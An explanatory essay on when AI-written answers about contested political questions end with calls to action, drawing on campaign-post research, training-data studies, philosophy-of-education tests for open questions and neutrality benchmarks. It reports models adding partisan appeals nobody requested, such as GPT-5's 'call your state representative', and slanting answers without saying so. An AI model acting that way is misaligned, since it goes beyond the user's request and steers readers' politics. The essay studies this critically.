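# Political Calls to Action in AI-Generated Text: Neutral Framing, Common Sense and Empathy on Contested Questions

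## What a political call to action is and how it gets into AI-written text

A political call to action is text that urges its reader to do something political, such as vote, donate, sign a petition, join a protest or contact an official. Parties and pressure groups write them deliberately. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, also write them, and sometimes add one to the end of an answer when the reader only wanted information. Developers then have to decide whether the ending favours one side of a dispute, and what the model should write instead. One approach is to say only what nearly everyone accepts. Another is to describe each side's concerns in words that side would accept. Neither is an established doctrine with its own literature. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that isolates the calls to action a model adds by itself, so most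 of the evidence comes from related research on election campaigns, chatbot persuasion and training data.

Suppose a user types "Summarise the debate over a carbon tax." The model drafts a few accurate paragraphs explaining that the tax puts a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide. Supporters argue that it cuts emissions more cheaply than regulation, and that the government can return the money to households. Opponents argue that it raises the cost of heating and driving, falls hardest on rural and poorer families, and may push factories abroad. The draft then ends with "Call your representative today and demand action."

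### Definitions from research on election posts

The most exact definitions come from researchers who labelled campaign posts in bulk and needed a rule that two people could apply in the same way. In *Automatized Detection and Annotation for Calls to Action*, Siskou, Giralt Mirón and colleagues (2022) studied Facebook and Twitter posts from elections in Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru. They counted any sentence that calls on its readers, directly or indirectly, to take part politically in an election. "Get out to vote!" is direct. "It is time to put an end to decades of the same old ones" is indirect, because it only complains about incumbents, but readers of a campaign post understand it as a request to vote them out. In a sample of 1,000 posts from Ecuador, two of the researchers found 185 calls to action by hand, 26 of them implicit. They left out appeals to donate, click a link or attend a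 demonstration because the political scientists they were helping wanted to study only voter mobilisation.

Achmann-Denkler, Haim and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Calls to Action in Multimodal Content*, used a broader notion for German Instagram material: statements or prompts that "explicitly encourage the audience to take immediate action". They recorded only whether a text contained one. Two years later, Achmann-Denkler, Helmig and colleagues (2026), in *Mobilize, Inform, Interact*, split the category up, using types that earlier campaign research had proposed:

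- Support: appeals for active participation, such as voting, donating or persuading others. A Christian Democratic (CDU) caption asking for both of the voter's votes on 26 September is a typical case.
- Inform: appeals to seek out political information, for instance by reading a party programme or following a link.
- Interact: appeals to like, comment or reply.
- No call to action: everything else.

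One text can carry several of these labels. "Call your representative today and demand action" would go under Support.

Coders can identify plain appeals to vote or donate fairly reliably, but softer calls to action much less so. The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when coders always agree. In the 2026 study it was 0.77 for Support, 0.63 for Inform and 0.43 for Interact. Event announcements fell between Inform and Support, and the automatic classifiers often missed slogans and hashtags. The scheme's own examples are also a little inconsistent. The 2024 paper describes sharing a party's post as a form of support, while the 2026 paper's example of Interact is a request to share a video reminding people to vote Social Democrat.

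In the last two weeks before Germany's 2021 federal election, only about 19% of Instagram posts and Stories (the platform's short-lived format) by parties and leading candidates contained an explicit call to action. A chatbot that ends a policy summary with an appeal is doing something that most of that campaign content did not do.

### Opinions, recommendations, slanted summaries and civic information

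An opinion, such as "A carbon tax is the best climate policy available," takes a position without urging the reader to act on it. US tax law uses this distinction in limiting how much charities may spend on lobbying. Under *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, in the eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its regulations, a message to the public normally counts as grass-roots lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation, reflects a view on it, and encourages the recipient to take action. A newsletter article that praises a pending bill and recommends its passage meets the first two conditions but not the third, which Alliance for Justice's fact sheet *What is Lobbying Under the 501h Election* (2021) terms a "call to action."

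A recommendation identifies which option suits someone. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compares language models with voting advice applications. At the user's request, these applications match the user's own policy choices to party positions and suggest a vote. If the tool added "so get to the polls on Sunday and vote for them", it would be making a call to action as well as a recommendation.

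A slanted summary takes a side through selection and wording, such as by giving five arguments for the tax and one against, and it can do this without urging readers to do anything. The carbon tax draft, by contrast, has a fair body and a partisan ending, so a reviewer who checks only the balance of arguments will approve it.

Practical civic information is harder to classify, because the same words can be used to inform people or to urge them to act. Siskou and colleagues counted election dates and countdowns to polling day as calls to action, reasoning that campaigns post them to get people to vote; 40% of the calls they found included one. But a chatbot that gives the date when a user asks for it is only answering a question. Context also matters under the US tax rule, where giving a legislator's telephone number counts as encouraging action but makes a message lobbying only if the message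 also expresses a view on specific legislation. A grading rubric for AI output in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) goes by content instead, allowing general guidance on voting, contacting officials or attending town halls, but not advocacy for a candidate, party or policy outcome. The two tests mostly agree, but they differ when a text argues for a bill and then prints the senator's number without comment.

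### Who asked for the call

The same closing sentence can be good service or an intrusion, depending on what the user wanted.

In the simplest case, the user asks for a call to action, as in "Write an email asking my neighbours to ring our representative in support of the carbon tax." Leaving the call out would fail the request. In a second case, the user's wording only hints at a call, as in "Why is Congress still sitting on its hands over carbon? Summarise the debate." The user is plainly annoyed and probably favours the tax, but has asked for a summary. A model that ends on "demand action" has treated the user's mood as an instruction. In the third case, the request is as neutral as the one in the running example, and the model adds the call unprompted.

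*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) comes closest to measuring calls to action that nobody specified. Participants chatted with a bot about the US minimum wage or college tuition rates for immigrants without legal status. The "plain" prompt told the bot to persuade the participant but gave no advice on how. A language model then searched batches of conversations for strategies that might explain why some bots persuaded better than others. It found ten, including "call-to-action messaging", which means suggesting concrete steps outside the chat. Another model scored all 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each strategy, and its scores correlated with a research assistant's ratings of 100 of them. GPT-5 under the plain prompt scored exceptionally high on calls to action, with lines like "call your state representative this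 week".

This is good evidence that at least one leading model makes such appeals without being told to. It is weaker evidence about the carbon tax case. The participants had not asked for a call to action, but the researchers had asked for persuasion, and a call to action is an obvious way to persuade. It is still unknown how often GPT-5 or any other model adds one to a neutral summary.

### How a model comes to add one

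Political calls to action probably get into AI-written text through the stages of training. These stages are well documented, but their links to a particular closing sentence are mostly inferred.

Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting it to predict each next word or word fragment. Outsiders can inspect that text for a few models. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did so for OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data, and later extended the work to OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They had language models classify each document in large random samples as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In OLMo 3's main pre-training set, 3.84% of documents leaned left and 2.17% leaned right.

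OLMo 2's data contains calls to action. One of the documents that Ceron and colleagues picked from it at random is a message in which the group Restore Oklahoma Public Education asks supporters to come to a State Board of Education meeting "to speak against the Common Core", a set of school standards used across many US states. The classifier labeled this message neutral, so sorting documents by political leaning does not identify the ones that contain calls to action. The study does not count how many documents contain a call to action or end with one.

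Opinion pieces, campaign emails and advocacy pages about climate policy often end by asking the reader to do something. It is fairly safe to infer that a model trained to continue such texts has learned this pattern, and that when its summary of the carbon tax debate starts to resemble an op-ed, it is likely to add an appeal.

Ceron and colleagues asked models to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements, in many wordings, and compared the answers with the positions in the training documents. Across eight policy areas, the average correlation between the two was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models generally favoured stronger environmental protection, so on this evidence a borrowed ending on a carbon tax would more probably support the tax than oppose it. But the researchers stress that a correlation does not show that changing the data would change the model. Agreeing with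 a survey statement is also different from urging readers to act on it.

After pre-training comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example conversations. Political material is scarcer and more lopsided at this stage than in pre-training. Ceron and colleagues found about six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. Some of the example replies for OLMo 2 also end with advice. In one, the assistant declines to help with secret GPS tracking, then recommends "open and honest conversations" within the family. That reply isn't about politics, but it shows a model learning from its developer's own examples to end an answer by telling people how to behave, and the habit could plausibly carry over to political subjects.

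In the last stage relevant here, people or other models compare candidate answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. There is little evidence for the common suspicion that raters like warm or rousing endings and so teach models to write them. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared several collections of ratings and found that raters favoured politer answers in most of them, but apparently not in one built from general "arena" votes, in which users choose between two chatbots' replies. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for discovering what raters prefer without deciding in advance what to look for. It found that Reddit users liked jokes and informality, which annotators in two other collections marked down. Tastes differ too much between groups of raters to assume a general preference for stirring conclusions, and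 neither finding concerns political endings in particular. How raters judge political answers depends a good deal on their written instructions.

In one documented case, a model giving feedback explicitly recommended such an ending. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method in which a model criticises a draft answer in words and then revises it, with no further training. In one example, the model criticises a draft answer to a politically tinged request that it treats as harmful. It recommends more empathy, a short lesson on peaceful engagement, and an item headed "Call to Action for Positive Behavior", which would encourage the user to contribute positively to the community and to political discourse. The suggested wording is bland and favours no party, but the draft had no call to action and the model proposed adding one as an improvement. A single example cannot show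 how common this is.

### Three endings for the carbon tax summary

"Call your representative today and demand action" makes no factual claim, so a fact-checker has no reason to flag it at the end of an accurate text about a carbon tax. But it takes a side, because "demand action" presupposes that the government is failing to act, which is how supporters of the tax see it. As most people would read the instruction, an opponent who wants the government to leave fuel prices alone cannot follow it without asking for something she does not want. "Today" adds urgency, which the two sides also disagree about. If the line were "Call your representative today and tell them to keep energy affordable", the same accurate paragraphs would lead to the other side's conclusion. Accuracy cannot settle which ending is right, because a carbon tax is partly a question of values, and informed people weigh climate,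 cost and fairness differently.

The US tax rule contains a close parallel. In one of its worked examples, a charity's newsletter reports on a bill, states the charity's support for it and names some undecided legislators, but gives a full and fair account of the facts. The story falls under the exception for nonpartisan analysis. In the next example, the charity adds only a request that readers contact those legislators, so the exception no longer applies and the story counts as lobbying.

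The parallel is limited because the rule governs charities' spending and requires a specific bill or proposal. In another of its examples, a pamphlet that urges the public to send legislators a coupon reading "I support a drug-free America" does not count as lobbying, because the slogan isn't tied to a particular measure. "Demand action" might not count either, for the same reason. A tax authority needs a boundary it can audit, but readers can tell which side a sentence favors even when it names no bill.

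Suppose the model ends with "Vote" instead. This is still a call to action, and Siskou and colleagues give "Let us fulfill our responsibility to vote" as a typical one. Supporters and opponents of the tax can both follow it, so it takes no side on the policy if the summary before it is balanced. But if the summary's last paragraph dwells on the harm delay would cause, readers will easily tell how they are supposed to vote. In either case, the user didn't ask for the instruction, and it adds nothing about carbon taxes.

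An informative ending might read, "The committee accepts written comments on the bill until Friday, for or against, through the form on its website." This gives both sides the same practical help and leaves the decision to the reader. It is useful only if the bill, comment period and form exist, and a model working from memory may get these details wrong. The user in the example didn't ask for this information, and a summary that stopped after the last argument would also have answered the question.

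## Shared political positions and questions without a correct answer

"Elections should be counted honestly" and "carbon should be taxed" are both political positions. A model that ends an answer with the first will annoy almost nobody, but ending with the second takes a side in a dispute. To tell such cases apart, a developer needs a test for whether a question is open, meaning that a fair speaker should leave the answer to the audience. Philosophers of education have worked on this for decades because teachers have a similar problem. They teach children from families of every political persuasion and strongly influence what those children come to believe. The comparison is imperfect, since pupils are young and have to attend, whereas most chatbot users are adults who chose to ask. But both the tests and their faults carry over fairly well.

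### The behavioural test

Charles Bailey, a philosopher of education, proposed the simplest test in 1971. As Bertucio (2016) explains in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, it counts an issue as controversial if a number of people disagree about it, whatever the subject. Its main advantage is that a developer could apply it by looking at polls or party programmes, without deciding who is right. This matters because declaring a question closed can itself be a partisan move. Some of the American teachers whom Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy studied wanted to teach same-sex marriage as a closed question, and treated opposition to it as morally equivalent to racism. Bertucio observes that for opponents this was "merely another sortie in an open conflict".

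Because some people deny that the Holocaust happened, the test wrongly classes whether it happened as a controversial question. In a 2014 case that Bertucio takes from Hess and McAvoy, a Californian school assignment had eighth-graders examine whether the Holocaust occurred or was propaganda for political and financial gain. Requiring a minimum level of disagreement, say a tenth of adults, would exclude this case. But the threshold would be arbitrary, and a successful disinformation campaign could make a factual question count as controversial by raising the share of doubters above it. The test would also have classed the legitimacy of slavery as uncontroversial in a society where nearly everyone with a voice accepted it.

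### The epistemic test and its critics

Robert Dearden, another philosopher of education, proposed in 1981 that an issue is controversial only if people can hold opposing views on it without being unreasonable. Michael Hand of the University of Birmingham gave this "epistemic criterion" its best-known defence in a 2008 article, and was still defending it in *Revisited* (2025). According to Tillson's summary in *When to teach for belief* (2017), teachers should teach claims we know to be true as true, try to talk students out of claims we know to be false, and explain without persuasion any other claim that is still a serious possibility. Holocaust denial therefore doesn't count as controversial, because the evidence against it is decisive.

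In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, Hand (2020) applies the same rule to morality, sorting moral standards by the strength of the case for them. He holds that there is decisively good reason to keep promises and not to cheat, so teachers should aim to convince pupils of these standards. He also sees decisively good reason to reject a ban on homosexual acts. A standard is controversial when the arguments are inconclusive, and his examples are that people should not eat meat and, more surprisingly, that they should vote in democratic elections. He argues that presenting every moral standard as controversial would be "tantamount to deception".

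Tillson reconstructs two arguments for the rule. The first is that if a teacher stays neutral when the evidence is decisive, pupils will conclude that evidence matters little and that consensus is what justifies belief. The second is that inconclusive evidence cannot by itself bring pupils to a belief, so a teacher who passes one on must have used something besides reasons, which is indoctrination.

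Neither argument is conclusive. Bryan Warnick and D. Spencer Smith answered the point about neutrality by noting that a maths teacher can withhold the answer to a problem without anyone thinking that no answer exists. Tillson answers the charge of indoctrination by pointing out that good reasons can persuade one person of a view that another still reasonably rejects. He still keeps the test for "momentous" claims, where being wrong can do serious harm, such as the claim that smoking greatly raises the risk of cancer. For these he would look for expert consensus, because teachers' authority mostly comes from experts. A chatbot answering a question about vaccines is in much the same position as a teacher.

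Tillson also disagrees with Hand about what makes teaching persuasive. Hand thinks it is the teacher's intention. Tillson thinks conduct matters too, including a nod or a passing "that's right", since two teachers with different intentions can behave identically. His version suits chatbots better because we can see that "demand action" pushes the reader toward one side without deciding whether a model intends anything.

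A more serious objection is that people disagree about what counts as a good reason. Dearden defined reason as the public knowledge and standards of proof that a society has developed so far. Bertucio accepts that this may work for science but, following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, argues that modern societies share no such knowledge or standards on moral questions. Rival camps each reason consistently from their own premises, but they have no shared way of comparing those premises. On this view, someone who calls a position unreasonable is only stating their own premises. The epistemic test then becomes the behavioural one again, because the majority of educators, or the loudest of them, will decide which questions are open.

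Hand answers that conscientious people do reach rational agreement on important questions in most areas of life, including which moral reasons are good ones. Both of them seem right about different cases. People with very different ethical theories agree that cheating is wrong. But disputes over abortion or euthanasia are largely about which reasons count, and political calls to action come from disputes like these.

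Hand's own use of the test illustrates the difficulty. In *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue* (2007), he concluded that moral objections to homosexuality are rationally indefensible, so schools should affirm that homosexual acts are legitimate. Many readers will agree, but this treats as settled a question that large religious communities consider open or answer the opposite way. In *The Epistemic Criterion* (2014), Trevor Cooling argued that Hand was too confident that reason could decide such questions. Sowey and Lockrobin (2020), in *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry*, warned that teachers may mistake their own controversial standards for uncontroversial ones. A developer writing rules for a model could easily make the same mistake. Gregory (2014), in *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues*, noted that scholars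 disagree even about the right framework for discussing same-sex marriage, and proposed that students examine that disagreement themselves.

### The political test

The American philosopher John Rawls expected free people reasoning in good faith to keep disagreeing about religion and morality. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he therefore set aside the question of which outlook is true and asked which political principles citizens with different outlooks could all accept. A Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist may each support freedom of worship for their own reasons, and Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. He also asked citizens to use "public reason" when arguing about the constitution and basic justice, which means offering reasons that others could accept as free and equal citizens, so a verse of scripture is not enough by itself.

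The argument for this test is that it explains how people who share no philosophy can still broadly share a position. "Elections should be counted honestly" passes easily, because the losers of next year's election have as much reason to want it as the winners, and they can agree on it without first settling what reason is.

However, an overlapping consensus means that a position is shared, while public reason only rules out some ways of arguing for one. Both sides of the carbon tax debate can argue within those limits. Supporters can point to the harm that emissions do to others, and opponents can point to heating bills. A model could therefore justify the tax using only public reasons and still be taking a side.

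Abortion shows how hard the test is to apply, even for Rawls, who devised it. In a footnote to the 1993 book, he wrote that any reasonable balance of the relevant political values would give women a right to abortion in the first trimester. Many opponents of abortion reject that balance and consider themselves reasonable. In 1997 Rawls explained that the footnote expressed his opinion and was not meant as an argument for the right.

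The test also depends on who counts as reasonable. Rawls limited it to citizens who are willing to treat one another as free and equal, which sensibly keeps slaveholders from vetoing abolition. But this limit presupposes liberal values. Bertucio makes this objection to John Petrovic, who wanted schools to use Rawlsian liberalism as their standard, arguing that its principles are not self-evident and are one set of assumptions among several. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, defends an evidence-based curriculum against critics who want its justification to be acceptable to all politically reasonable people. He argues that if children are worse off for not knowing that masks reduce the spread of airborne viruses, that is a reason to teach it.

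### Facts, values and questions that change status

In a 2017 interview with the education magazine Kappan, Diana Hess, a researcher and former social studies teacher, separated empirical questions, which observation or experiment can answer, from policy questions about what to do. She also separated settled questions, which have an answer broadly agreed to be well warranted, from open ones, which are still in dispute. Whether the climate is changing and whether humans are causing it are settled empirical questions, and Hess thinks it "highly problematic" to have students debate whether it is changing. What to do about it is an open policy question. So is whether the United States should have a single-payer health system, in which one public fund pays for everyone's care.

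A model cannot assume that every factual question has a known answer or that every political question is open. Nobody can say with much confidence how far a given carbon tax would cut emissions over twenty years, although that is an empirical question. Whether women should have the vote is a policy question, but it is settled in most of the world.

Whether to tax carbon is partly a factual question and partly a question of values. Economists can estimate, within a range, how much fuel prices would rise and which households would lose money after a rebate. People who accept the same estimates can still disagree about how much to give up now to spare others later, and how much of the burden it is fair to put on someone who has to drive forty miles to work. A good summary would be firm about the warming, give a range for the estimates and leave the value judgements to the reader. Phrases such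 as "dangerous warming" and "affordable energy" make this harder because they mix a measurement with a judgement.

Questions can also open or close over time. Dearden's example was the far side of the moon, about which people could reasonably disagree until there was evidence. Women's suffrage was open and bitterly disputed in Britain and the United States in 1900. Hess calls this kind of change "tipping", and it can go in either direction. She told Kappan that Americans were debating many questions "that we thought were settled". Language models learn mostly from text written before a cut-off date, so they may go on treating a question as settled after it has reopened.

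Hess and McAvoy propose their own test, which they call "politically authentic". As Bertucio describes it, schools should prepare students for debates that have real consequences, even if some of the positions in them are irrational. Combined with Hess's rule about settled facts, this gives a mixed standard, under which a factual question is open if the evidence hasn't settled it and a policy question is open if it is in live political dispute. For a chatbot, that looks more workable than any of the pure tests. It treats the question of whether the Holocaust happened as closed, and it doesn't require a developer to rule on whether opponents of a carbon tax are reasonable. But it works badly for basic rights. If a sizeable movement wanted to take the vote away from a minority, the question would count as open under the mixed standard, and Rawls's test gives the better answer.

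### No correct answer, or no agreed answer

A chatbot that declines to take sides may say that "there is no right answer", which is a stronger claim than it needs to make. Moral realists hold that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, capital punishment is either wrong or it isn't, and disagreement shows only that somebody is mistaken. Many campaigners are realists in practice. An abolitionist who thinks executions are wrong everywhere does not regard this as a matter of taste, and neither does someone who thinks that murderers deserve to die. A chatbot that tells them no correct answer exists contradicts them both, which it could avoid by saying that people who have thought hard about the question disagree.

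Hand's category of controversial standards needs only the weaker claim that the arguments are inconclusive, so we do not know whether the standard is justified. There may still be a correct answer. Kelly (2006) describes the same situation from the perspective of someone who holds firm beliefs on controversial issues but recognises that the people on the other side are not simply foolish or careless. Such a person can be confident of having the right answer and still accept that the dispute is unsettled.

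The weaker claim also avoids an inconsistency. A model that declined to recommend a carbon tax because values have no correct answers could not consistently say that slavery was wrong. It could say so if it declined because informed people disagree about the tax and the arguments have not settled the matter.

### From a shared goal to a contested bill

Hand counts helping those in need among the basic moral standards that everyone has decisive reason to accept. It is hard to find a politician of any party who wants more children to grow up poor. Suppose, then, that a model writes "Nearly everyone wants less child poverty, so ask your senator to support this bill", and that the bill would pay parents a monthly sum for each child. To get from the first half of the sentence to the second, a reader has to accept all of the following:

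1. The payments would reduce child poverty, on a measure the reader cares about and after allowing for any parents who work less as a result.
2. They would do so better than other uses of the money, such as wage subsidies, housing or childcare.
3. The gain is worth the cost to other goals, such as lower taxes, less public debt or fairness to people without children.
4. This particular text, with its amounts and eligibility rules, is worth passing now instead of waiting for a better one.
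5. The reader should spend time on it.

Research can help estimate the effect on poverty and compare the bill with alternatives. It cannot determine how much public debt a one-point drop in the poverty rate is worth, and it is not much use in deciding whether to hold out for a better bill. A reader can fully share the goal and still disagree at any step. Suppose 95% of people share the goal, and 80% of those remaining are persuaded at each of the first four steps. Then 39% are left in favour of the bill.

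People sometimes support the same bill for different reasons. In 2018 the US Senate voted 87 to 12 for the First Step Act, which shortened some federal prison sentences. Some conservatives backed it to reduce prison spending, and some liberals backed it because they thought the sentences were unjust. A measure can therefore have wider support than any single reason for it. To judge whether a call to action takes a side, a developer has to check whether people agree on the action itself, because whether they agree on the goal is weak evidence either way.

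Occasionally a means is so close to the goal that people who agree on the goal also agree on the means. Anyone who wants honest elections wants officials to count valid ballots. But a call to require photo identification at the polls is contested, and its supporters and opponents both appeal to honest elections.

### Hard cases

Telling people to vote takes no side on a carbon tax, but it isn't quite a shared position either. Hand classes it as controversial. Hardly any party campaigns against voting, yet millions of people don't vote, and Jehovah's Witnesses generally abstain on religious grounds. The right to vote is secure on Rawls's test, but a duty to vote is much less so. Australia fines people who don't vote, while Britain lets them choose. In AI-generated text, informing readers of their right to vote and the registration deadline is easier to defend than telling them to vote.

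"Oppose slavery" is a settled position under all the tests today. In the United States of 1850, the behavioural test would have made slavery an open question, and Dearden's version of the epistemic test might have done the same, because it ties reason to the standards of the period. Rawls's test excludes slavery at any date, since no one can own a person and treat that person as free and equal. A model can therefore say flatly that slavery is wrong. The same does not apply to "boycott goods from this region" or "support reparations", even though people defend both on the same principle.

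"Get vaccinated" can involve a factual claim, medical advice and a political question, which need separate treatment. The measles vaccine prevents measles, and Tillson's argument about momentous claims is a strong reason to say so plainly, because a parent who believes otherwise puts a child at risk. Whether a particular person should have a particular vaccine is a medical question that depends on age and health. It is not political in itself, although vaccination against Covid-19 became tied to party loyalty in the United States. Whether schools should turn away unvaccinated children is a contested value question about liberty and the protection of others. People dispute all these points, so a model that followed the behavioural test would hedge on all of them, including whether the measles vaccine works, where hedging could do real harm.

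"Abolish the death penalty" depends partly on facts, such as whether executions deter murder and how often courts convict the innocent. Even if everyone agreed on those facts, some people would still think that certain crimes deserve death, and others that the state should never kill a prisoner. Both sides can argue in terms that Rawls would allow. The level of dispute varies from place to place. Abolition is close to official consensus in the European Union, where no member has the death penalty and countries must abolish it to join. Japan and many US states keep the death penalty, and in Texas, abolition is a campaign slogan.

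For positions like this, the developer of a chatbot used worldwide has to decide which society's disagreement counts. The behavioural test gives different answers in different countries. The epistemic test does not, so Hand's conclusion about homosexuality would be the same in Amsterdam as in Kampala, where the law punishes homosexual acts with prison. A model that followed local opinion would treat gay people's basic rights as debatable wherever enough people thought they were, but ignoring local opinion makes the developer the judge for every society. Calls to action are easier to handle, because a model can leave them out in both cities and still explain the law and the arguments about it.

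### Whether models recognise a debatable question

*DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice that a question is debatable. The researchers gathered 2,941 questions from two earlier datasets and the web. For each question, GPT-4 used documents from domains such as .edu and .gov to draft several "partial answers", each giving one point of view. Three annotators checked the drafts, and the researchers removed 767 that at least two of them found substandard. They then asked twelve models 1,000 of the questions, without hinting that these were debatable, and had another model mark whether each reply acknowledged a dispute.

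Most replies did. With Microsoft's Phi-3 medium as the marker, the share was 95% for GPT-4o, 86% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 72% for Phi-3 mini, the lowest of the twelve. With Qwen2 1.5B as the marker, the shares were 98%, 92% and 79%. The marking matched human judgements only about 80% of the time, so small gaps between models mean little. On 200 of the questions, asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a detailed answer and telling it that the question was debatable raised its share from 86.5% to 98%.

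The models differed more in how many viewpoints they covered. To measure this, Xu and colleagues gave each reply to a small language model, asked it to restate the reply, and calculated how improbable each partial answer was as the model's output. This measure, called perplexity, is low when the reply already contains that answer's viewpoint. GPT-4o scored 3.07 and Qwen2 0.5B 6.56. Length probably explains part of the gap, since GPT-4o's replies averaged 434 tokens (words or word fragments) and Qwen2 0.5B's only 72.

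The models tested all date from 2023 or 2024 and are several generations older than current ones. Besides those already named, they were GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, two sizes of Llama 3, Qwen2 7B, Phi-3 small and Gemma 2 9B. The paper appeared in March 2026, but Xu and colleagues had released a first version in August 2024.

A bigger weakness of the design is that the main test contains no settled questions for comparison, so a model that added "this is debated" to every reply would score 100%. Xu and colleagues warn that developers could use the measure to build models that present settled facts as open. Some of their examples suggest that the dataset already leans that way. They introduce "How do crop circles form?" as a topic that inherently lacks a fixed answer, and their illustration of the method includes the view that extraterrestrials make them. People make crop circles, as two English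 hoaxers showed in 1991. Another question is whether birth order affects personality. Large studies can test this, and one of the partial answers reports that they found no meaningful effect.

The researchers instructed annotators to remove partial answers that violated basic ethics. Their example is advocacy of segregation on grounds of racial superiority, which would have passed the behavioural test.

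A better benchmark would mix open and settled questions and count how often a model treats either kind as the other. It would also need to score the endings of political answers separately, since an answer can acknowledge a dispute and still end with a partisan call to action.

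## What it means for a political answer to be neutral

When a model recognises that a political question is open, developers usually want its answer to be neutral. Researchers test for at least four things under that name: whether readers see a slant in the answer, whether it includes every reasonable view, whether the model would treat a request from the other side in the same way, and whether both sides approve of the answer equally and as much as possible. An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another, and the tests differ a good deal in how they treat a call to action at the end.

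### Why full neutrality is out of reach

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, take neutrality to mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no model can fully achieve it. Part of their argument is conceptual. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which are political commitments. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate position is still a position. Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. And nobody can verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. The rest of the argument is technical. The people who choose the training data and rate the answers bring their own leanings to the work. Because a model's word choice is partly random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular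 user a slanted answer.

For a summary of the carbon tax debate, the point about moderates matters more in practice than the point about the status quo. It means that a model cannot become neutral by recommending a compromise, such as a small tax with a full rebate. In a country without a carbon tax, an answer with no call to action suits opponents because it leaves the law as it is. Few people would call that taking sides, just as few would accuse a referee of it for letting the clock run when one team is ahead.

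Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and propose eight ways of approximating it. Four apply to single answers. A model can refuse, which is clear and safe but frustrates users and may keep some from learning their own rights. It can avoid the question by saying something related. For example, a model asked how much of a budget should go to schools might reply that schools teach children from five to eighteen. It can present all the reasonable viewpoints ("reasonable pluralism"), which makes answers long and can give weak positions more credibility than they deserve. Or it can take a side but label the answer as biased ("output transparency").

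Three more approximations apply to a system's behaviour across all its answers. "Uniform neutrality" means answering consistently, whoever asks and whichever camp the question concerns. A model that expresses a feeling about Donald Trump should express a similar one about Barack Obama. "Reflective neutrality" means matching each user's leaning. "System transparency" means that developers publish what they know about a model's leanings, perhaps as a "political nutrition label". However, Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a biased model can influence even users who know about its bias. The last approximation applies to the whole range of models in use. Each model may lean, as newspapers do, provided that they lean in different directions and users can choose among them. Fisher and colleagues accept that no such range exists yet, because most models lean liberal.

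Under reasonable pluralism, the model would leave out an unrequested "demand action". Under output transparency, it would keep the phrase and add a warning. Under reflective neutrality, it would use the phrase with users who already support the tax and give opponents the opposite appeal. Its answers would then be partisan in every conversation, which is hard to describe as neutral in any ordinary sense.

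Fisher and colleagues also checked which techniques models were using for single answers. GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested, sorted the answers by technique, and its labels agreed with human judgement on about 75% of a small sample. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in 21% of its answers, and Llama 3.3 did so in 8%. The researchers also wrote 48 statements based on the UN's declaration of human rights, for which they wanted a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 69% of these, treating broadly shared positions as contested. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on the same work, reports that of the ten models tested, the open-source ones were generally more biased. All of these models are now well out of date, but the human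 rights result shows why a developer has to decide which questions are open before applying any standard of neutrality.

### No perceived slant

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let readers judge whether an answer is neutral. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Republicans saw this slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in models from seven.

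When asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness" and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers judged the answer left-leaning. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, the answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often. Readers found these answers less biased and better, and were more inclined to trust them.

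Hall later described a rerun of the study, with models released by late summer 2025, in *AI's Political Architecture*. Readers rated every major model except Google's Gemini as left-leaning, and xAI's Grok as the most left-leaning. Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to the answers that scored as unslanted, which is some evidence that people don't only want a chatbot that agrees with them.

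The advantage of this definition is that researchers don't have to decide where the political centre lies. But an ending can urge a specific policy and still count as neutral. If half the readers thought "Ask your representative to back a small carbon tax with a full rebate" leaned left and the other half thought it leaned equally far right, the average would be zero. A refusal would also count as neutral, since an answer that says nothing about the tax gives readers little slant to detect. Hall also warns that readers may see a slant in a factually correct answer, and that neutral wording can favour the status quo.

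### Inclusion of every reasonable view

A neutral answer might instead be one that includes every reasonable view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) named this "Overton pluralism", after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable in public debate. The paper defines the window for a question as all reasonable answers to it. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. These conditions resemble the epistemic and behavioural tests for open questions, and the window is wide because an answer needs to meet only one of them.

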